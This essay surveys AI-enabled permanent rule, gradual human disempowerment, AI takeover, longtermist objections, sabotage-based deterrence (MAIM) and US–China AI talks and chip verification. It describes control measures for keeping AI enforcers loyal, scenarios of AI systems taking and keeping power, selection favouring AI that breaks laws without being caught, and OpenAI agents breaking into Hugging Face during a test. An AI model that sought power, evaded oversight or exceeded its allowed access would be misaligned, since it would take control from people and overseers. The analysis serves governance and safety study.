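*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether AGI could remove the causes of past governments' fall, such as foreign intervention, the death of leaders, rebellion, and new technologies that favour new values. It concludes that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

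The regime would first need to preserve its aims. Judges still argue about what the framers of the American constitution meant, because the framers wrote down only a little of what they thought. Instead of relying on a written text, a regime could train an AI to understand its principles in detail, store it, and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult case arose. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the constitution they helped to write.

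Digital storage makes accidental changes very unlikely. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of containing an error at a given point, and the regime uses the majority version, the chance of a wrong result is 0.03%, or 0.001% with five copies. Keeping copies on different continents would protect them from anything short of a worldwide disaster.

The regime would also need enforcers who stayed loyal. AI systems do not age, and a regime could use them to replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise join a coup. However, an AI has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a version that has passed extensive tests, and using less experienced copies to supervise more experienced ones. If some argument reliably turned the AI systems against the regime's principles, the regime could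 keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

Finally, the regime would need to have no rival strong enough to overthrow it. A state without such a rival could watch for threats everywhere. In 2022, a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so using one to watch a single person continuously would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and they think a dominant regime could manage with far less surveillance than that.

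The death of leaders may be the least important of these causes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so having loyal enforcers and no rivals matters more than immortality.

The argument for permanent rule has two main weaknesses. First, it requires people to solve the alignment problem, at least for AI of about human ability. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could do this because, without competitors, it could take slow and expensive precautions. If it failed, AI systems would probably end up ruling instead. Second, copies of the same AI may all misunderstand a new situation in the same way, and a majority vote would not correct the mistake. Using copies with different experience would reduce this problem,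 but nobody has run an institution this way for even a year.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that very long-lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, which a regime could achieve by letting society stagnate. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

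### Permanent rule without a perfect plan

A regime might not need all these abilities when it took power. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How long a regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years and halves in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, with the periods still doubling in length, the regime has a 48% chance of lasting about 1,300 years, a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million years, and no chance of lasting forever.

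MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring dangerous weapons and social upheaval within a few years, so even a well-meaning government that won an AI race might introduce worldwide surveillance as a temporary measure. The government would then have the means to stay in power, and its leaders could easily persuade themselves that giving up power was too dangerous.

Lock-in does not always require a single ruler. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. Two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could check what the systems were designed to do. Such a treaty might be good, since it could permanently prevent a war.

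MacAskill also points out that a regime could change beyond recognition and still have lasting effects. He follows Finnveden and colleagues in treating lock-in as a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about some feature of the future. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence was created, its government might look completely different in 500 years, but the range of likely futures could still differ from the range that Chinese dominance would have produced.

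### Extinction and rule by AI

Human extinction is permanent by definition, but it might not leave the world without a civilisation. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop advanced technology in that time if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These guesses are extremely speculative, but together they imply only about a one in four chance that human extinction would leave this part of the universe without a civilisation. Extinction would still kill everyone alive and prevent any human descendants.

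If AI systems took control, they could stay in power by the same methods as an AI-enforced dictatorship. They might drift from their original goals or fight one another, but humans would not necessarily regain control as a result.

The possibility of an AI takeover raises a problem for people who think that preventing extinction is the only predictable way to influence the far future. An AI civilisation might flourish for millions of years after a takeover, so anyone who calls this a permanent disaster is comparing the values of two civilisations. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people should be able to make that comparison but not one between an American and a Chinese future.

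### Would civilisation recover from a nuclear war?

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die, mostly of hunger, after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Other researchers doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere.

If 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would remain, as many as were alive in 1960. Even if only 100 million survived, their descendants would number 8 billion again after about 440 years of 1% annual growth. Survivors would have books, machinery and plenty of scrap metal, but less easily accessible coal and oil than people had during the first industrial revolution. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would permanently destroy humanity's potential within a century at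 about 1 in 1,000. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10.

A civilisation that recovered would differ from the one before the war. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. In England, the shortage of workers helped raise wages and weaken serfdom, while landowners in much of eastern Europe later tightened their control over peasants. Historians disagree about how much the plague contributed to either change, but the contrast suggests that it would be very hard to predict what kind of society would follow a nuclear war.

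A war that didn't kill everyone would probably postpone the question of who controls advanced AI. The survivors could build it later, perhaps with Brazil or Australia among the leading countries, and the danger of lock-in would return. The war might still have a lasting effect if it determined who led that later race, or made people willing to accept a world government with no limits on its power.

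### How a race with no winner could become permanent

A permanent outcome could occur without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually hand over their influence and lose the means of getting it back.

Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that governments and markets need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose wages let them buy what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, every state could be in that position.

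Governments and companies might let AI replace workers and soldiers because they feared falling behind their rivals. Companies that profited could then pay for lobbying and advertising to protect the change. By the time most voters wanted to reverse it, they might have no labour to withhold, the state might not need their taxes, and the army might no longer include anyone who would refuse to fire on them.

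*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a similar argument from evolution. Natural selection requires variation, a way of passing on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build different ones and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that delegate decisions to AI to gain an advantage over those that resist doing so. He also expects AI systems to become selfish. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may make more money and spread faster.

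If countries that delegate most decisions to AI grow by 10% a year and more cautious countries grow by 5%, the delegating countries would go from a tenth of the world economy to nine-tenths in about 94 years. The cautious countries would by then be nearly 100 times as rich as they were, but they would have little influence over the world. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford to live.

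### Would people and their AI systems go along with it?

Some philosophers doubt that selection would make AI selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call Hendrycks's argument "not compelling as it stands". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which produces systems that flatter and obey people rather than want to dominate them. Selection by humans similarly made dogs friendlier than wolves.

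Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks the danger is further off than some biologists claim. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that a threat this serious justifies precautions before anyone is certain about it.

The critics have a good point about present-day AI, whose makers test it and discard versions that customers dislike. But even perfectly obedient AI would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An obedient robot army would still replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and the government that built one would still gain an advantage over its rivals.

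Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios depict every development as making the next one worse, with hardly anyone organising against it. He expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI exists, because people react to what they think is coming. Local campaigns have already stopped some American data centres.

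A country's resistance to a technology is more likely to last if no rival can exploit it. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost entirely suppressed the use of guns during its long period of isolation, though historians disagree about how far it did so. Japan rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country that restricted AI today would face capable rivals from the beginning. People would have many chances to reverse a gradual loss of control in its early stages, but in a race they would have more to lose by taking each one.

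### Do the effects wash out?

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their choices affect the far future. Critics reply that these effects "wash out", because later events erase them or nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives several reasons to take this objection seriously. Forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead, small differences can have large and unpredictable effects in complex systems, and hardly anyone in history has correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries later.

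Tarsney points out that people have lasting influence only if the good state of affairs they bring about lasts and the bad alternative would have lasted too. Suppose AI gains control in 2035 because of a hurried race, but would have gained it by 2085 anyway through ordinary commercial competition. People would have lost fifty years of self-government because of the race, which is a terrible loss, but the long-run trajectory would hardly have changed.

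Later events can also cancel the difference an outcome makes. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Tarsney's paper gives the example of spending $1 million on pandemic research to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation. The benefit disappears if something else destroys civilisation later.

The value of a longer-lasting outcome depends on what people do with the extra time. Tarsney considers a future in which humanity stays on Earth without growing, and one in which it spreads through space and its potential value grows with the cube of time. If the yearly chance of an event that would cancel the benefit falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected benefit becomes 10 times larger on Earth but 10,000 times larger in the expanding civilisation. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism mostly survives, but that it may depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Many people reasonably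 refuse to base decisions on such chances.

David Thorstad, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion came up earlier, makes a related objection about extinction. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out every century, it can expect to survive for four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. People who think extinction risk is very high should therefore expect less long-term benefit from reducing it than they usually claim.

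The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safer. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, removing this century's 20% risk would add 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence that the risk will fall so far. AI-enforced institutions might lower it that much by preventing wars and engineered plagues indefinitely, but similar institutions could also keep a dictatorship in power.

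MacAskill replies to the general objection that the future need not be as changeable as the past. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it eventually settles in one slot. If AI can lock in a regime, people can see that it matters who is in power at that point without forecasting a thousand years of politics. They only need to forecast the next few decades and judge whether the lock-in mechanism would work.

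This is a good reply to the claim that nothing lasts, but it gives less reason to think anyone can tell which outcome would be better. An American victory could lead to a dictatorship within thirty years, and a Chinese one could eventually lead to reform. It is easier to predict that locking in any government's values too early would be a mistake, because a government that can still change can correct its errors. Even a policy of keeping change possible would need something stable to protect it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be made permanent but still allow changes through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

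## Whether deterrence or agreement could restrain the race

If an AI race could produce a result that lasts for centuries, governments have good reason to slow it before anyone wins. They could threaten to wreck one another's projects, or agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state would try to stop any rival that was about to gain decisive power. If each power can cripple the others' AI projects, and all of them know it, nobody gains by trying to reach superintelligence alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either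 superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and that they do not advocate attacks.

A state could carry out the threat in stages. It would begin by spying on the rival's project. It might then bribe an engineer or hack the developer to corrupt a training run, so that the model turned out worse than expected and nobody knew why. If the rival carried on, the state could use cyberattacks to shut down the power or cooling at a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

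A state's threat to attack deters a rival only under four conditions. The state must be able to see how far the rival has got. Both must know which step would provoke an attack. The attack must work, and it must not start a war worse than losing the race.

These conditions are stricter than those for nuclear deterrence. A country that cannot stop a nuclear attack can still retaliate afterwards, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of noticing a rival's bid for superintelligence in time, an 80% chance of then deciding to attack, and an 80% chance that the attack works. It would stop the bid only about half the time. If the rival gains 100 from success and loses 50 if sabotaged, its expected gain is about 23, so it goes ahead. If each chance is 95%, the state stops 86% of bids. The rival then has an expected loss of about 29, so it holds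 back.

### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see each other's progress clearly enough, or be confident enough that sabotage would work, for the threat to be reliable. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that spies can reveal much of a rival's progress because AI companies employ many people and guard their secrets poorly. That is plausible for American companies today, but less so for a Chinese project that keeps its researchers in China. The threat of sabotage also gives every state a reason to hide its best work.

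Deciding where to draw the red line is harder still. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that improve themselves without people, which suggests drawing the line at fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. A line at full automation might leave a rival too little time to notice and respond. Companies are also approaching full automation gradually. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research largely by itself in August, and Beijing would have no obvious reason to attack at that level rather than at 15% or 60%.

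Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, since neither superpower said exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons. But a company's gradual automation of its own research is easy to miss, whereas a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have been unmistakable.

Sabotage may also only delay a rival. Around 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them, and by 2013 it had roughly twice as many as before the attack. An AI project's chips are expensive and slow to replace, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An attacker could therefore destroy the data centre and leave the rival with the model. Corrupting a training run might also damage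 the part of the training that keeps the model under control.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first, over something being built on its rival's territory, and the rival might hit back. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states limit this danger by building large data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how they would escalate. Both measures would help, but bombing a nuclear power's territory would still be very risky even if nobody lived nearby.

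The strongest defence of MAIM is that its critics compare it with a perfect deterrent, when the real alternatives may be an unrestrained race or an unenforceable treaty. States will be able to sabotage one another's projects whether or not the practice has a name. The threat of sabotage would probably make a government hesitate to start an openly announced crash programme in a few enormous data centres. It is much less likely to restrain several companies that automate their research a little more each month.

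### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps toward a slower race. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate the pace of progress as an industry. Finally, governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

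The first step is useful even if the others fail, because companies that can quickly see each other's hidden progress have less to fear from slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts. Competition law is an obstacle to the second step, and customers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. Governments could remove that obstacle by permitting such agreements, or they could impose limits themselves. The third step depends on the Chinese government.

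Barnett and Scher would go further. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it for an internationally coordinated halt. Building the switch first would let governments begin preparing before they agreed on how dangerous AI was. But whoever controlled it would have great power over everyone else's AI.

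Wang, who co-authored MAIM, also sounds less confident than he did in 2025 that states can manage superintelligence. In an essay of 22 November 2026, reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. He wants researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

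Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so such proposals may receive more attention in 2027. Trump could still veto them. After meeting Xi in September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead over China of at least a year, longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months, and said a country that is ahead should not open up its technology to others. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls American developers' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

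The US chip controls help explain Beijing's objection. If both countries slowed down while the controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its latest rules on chips and remote computing to suppress Chinese AI.

The United States could relax its export controls in return for limits and inspections. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls out of the September talks. The bargain would also be risky for the United States, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. CNA does not report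 that he asked for any limits on Chinese AI in return.

### What inspectors could check

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Each would need to know how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were doing. Governments can already do some of this:

| Task | Possible now | Not yet possible |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Recording new chips as they leave the few factories that make them | A complete count of chips already sold, resold or smuggled |
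| Monitoring data centres | Finding large sites by satellite and electricity use | Reliably telling from outside whether a site is training a model or serving customers |
| Inspecting training runs | Sending evaluators into a company that agrees to it | A proven way for a rival state to check a run without learning its secrets |

Counting new chips is feasible because few companies can make advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, three companies supply nearly all the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would also have to visit the Chinese factories that produce Huawei's chips. Inspectors could give each chip a unique identifier and record every sale.

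Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips a country had declared. If a developer with 100,000 declared chips secretly used 1,000 for a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, provided inspectors could tell what each chip had been used for. The developer's best way to cheat would be to use undeclared chips. Sampling would miss these, so inspectors would have to rely on spies, informers and unexplained electricity use.

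A big training run is hard to hide. The largest known runs of 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, they would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as roughly 170,000 American homes.

The limit on computing power would have to fall as methods improved. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, in three years a developer could get the same result with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. That would be about 5,400 chips drawing 7 or 8 megawatts, which the developer could hide in an ordinary factory building. A fixed limit would therefore work for a few years at most. Lowering it every year would keep the agreement effective for longer, but would bring more and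 more ordinary businesses under inspection.

It is also difficult to tell whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so meters on the network cables could distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

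In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check training runs directly:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run on computers they trust, and see whether they get the next version in the record.
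4. They compare the record with the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.

A developer that had used its chips for something else would have fingerprints it could not explain. But the record would contain the company's most valuable secrets, so both governments would need a computer that neither could tamper with or copy from. They would also need chips that could resist an intelligence agency with months of physical access. Engineers have ideas for both, but no rival states have tried such a system.

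Research by people is harder to monitor than chips. A team could find a much better training method using a few hundred chips, without breaking a limit on large training runs, and its discovery could make that limit obsolete. An agreement would therefore need whistleblowers and outside evaluators as well as electricity meters. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems after the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that a company can admit outsiders when it is willing to. Admitting Chinese inspectors to OpenAI, or American inspectors to DeepSeek, would be a much bigger step.

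### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The subject returned under Trump as part of trade negotiations. At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Beijing described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

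Trump and Xi adopted the idea in Washington later that week. Their governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House's version uses Trump's term, "super intelligence".

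A channel like this could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might take it for a government attack, especially if it already feared sabotage of the kind MAIM describes. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, a question the published texts leave open.

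A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, which may make such a refusal less likely.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next talks to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later, a new rule tightened the chip controls. Bessent's department, the Treasury, directed and wrote it with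 the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should never carry out a major military action without human involvement. That would cover much more than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific military limits. The article also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If a single approval is enough, an army could comply while leaving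 thousands of later decisions to machines.

Trump's remarks on regulating AI have been mixed. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, and according to a Fox News report, he said they both wanted regulations. At the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He may want guardrails that each country sets for itself, but these would do little to reassure a rival that could not inspect them.

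The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Neither China nor the United States has published a commitment to slow AI development, limit computing power or accept inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If he is right, a Chinese model that overtook the American ones might end the dialogue.

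The talks may still help the two countries reach a treaty later. A treaty would need to define a dangerous model, and officials who have compared methods for testing models would find it easier to agree on a definition. For now, the talks reduce the risk that the two countries misread an accident, but they don't make either country less likely to race.

### What Russia's absence changes

Russia takes no part in the US–China dialogue, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their first three-way meeting. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on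 AI, but Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* does not mention AI in its account of the declaration.

An agreement to limit training could begin without Russia, which has few chips for now. The United States and China would need to keep Russia from acquiring many more, and China would have to enforce that restriction on its own companies.

Russia poses a more immediate problem for deterrence by sabotage. The United States and China can threaten each other because each has valuable AI projects to lose. Russia has few, but it has skilled hackers, submarines that can reach undersea cables, and thousands of nuclear warheads to discourage retaliation. It could sabotage an American data centre at little risk to its own AI industry. If it hid its role, Washington might blame Beijing, which could cause a crisis between two countries that had kept to their understanding.

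Nuclear diplomacy also shows why a country that is behind may refuse limits. China rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A state that trails in AI could reject a freeze for the same reason. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so the three countries would have to rebuild nuclear arms control while devising limits on AI.

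### One treaty that worked and one that failed

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the START I treaty in 1991. Each side then had about 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads, and the treaty limited each to 6,000, counted by agreed rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Both had met these limits by December 2001.

The treaty gave each country many ways to check on the other. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and bases, and inspectors made more than 1,000 visits to verify the lists. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Each side had to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. The US Air Force cut up hundreds of B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open, where Russian satellites could photograph them.

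The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

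Mistrust helped to keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with an inspection team and found that they had closed. Such visits in the 1970s might have removed one of the Soviet reasons for cheating, though probably not all of them.

START I did better partly because of inspections and partly because the Cold War was ending, Russia could not afford its old arsenal, and both governments wanted to reduce their forces anyway. Missiles are also much easier to count than germs. A missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle, and has no civilian use except launching satellites, whereas a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccines.

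Frontier AI currently resembles both nuclear and biological weapons. Its data centres are large enough to count, like missile silos, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. As training becomes more efficient, AI development will look more like biological weapons work, which can be done at small sites with plausible civilian explanations. Governments that want an agreement as easy to verify as START I therefore have a reason to negotiate soon.

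Secret cheating could also matter more in AI, where a decisive advantage might leave other states unable to respond. The Soviet Union gained no such advantage from its germ weapons, and the United States could rely on its nuclear deterrent throughout. Parties to an AI treaty would therefore have to detect cheating early enough to restart their own programmes or stop the cheat. The threat of sabotage could support such a treaty, because a state caught breaking an agreed and inspected limit would have crossed a much clearer line than any that exists today.
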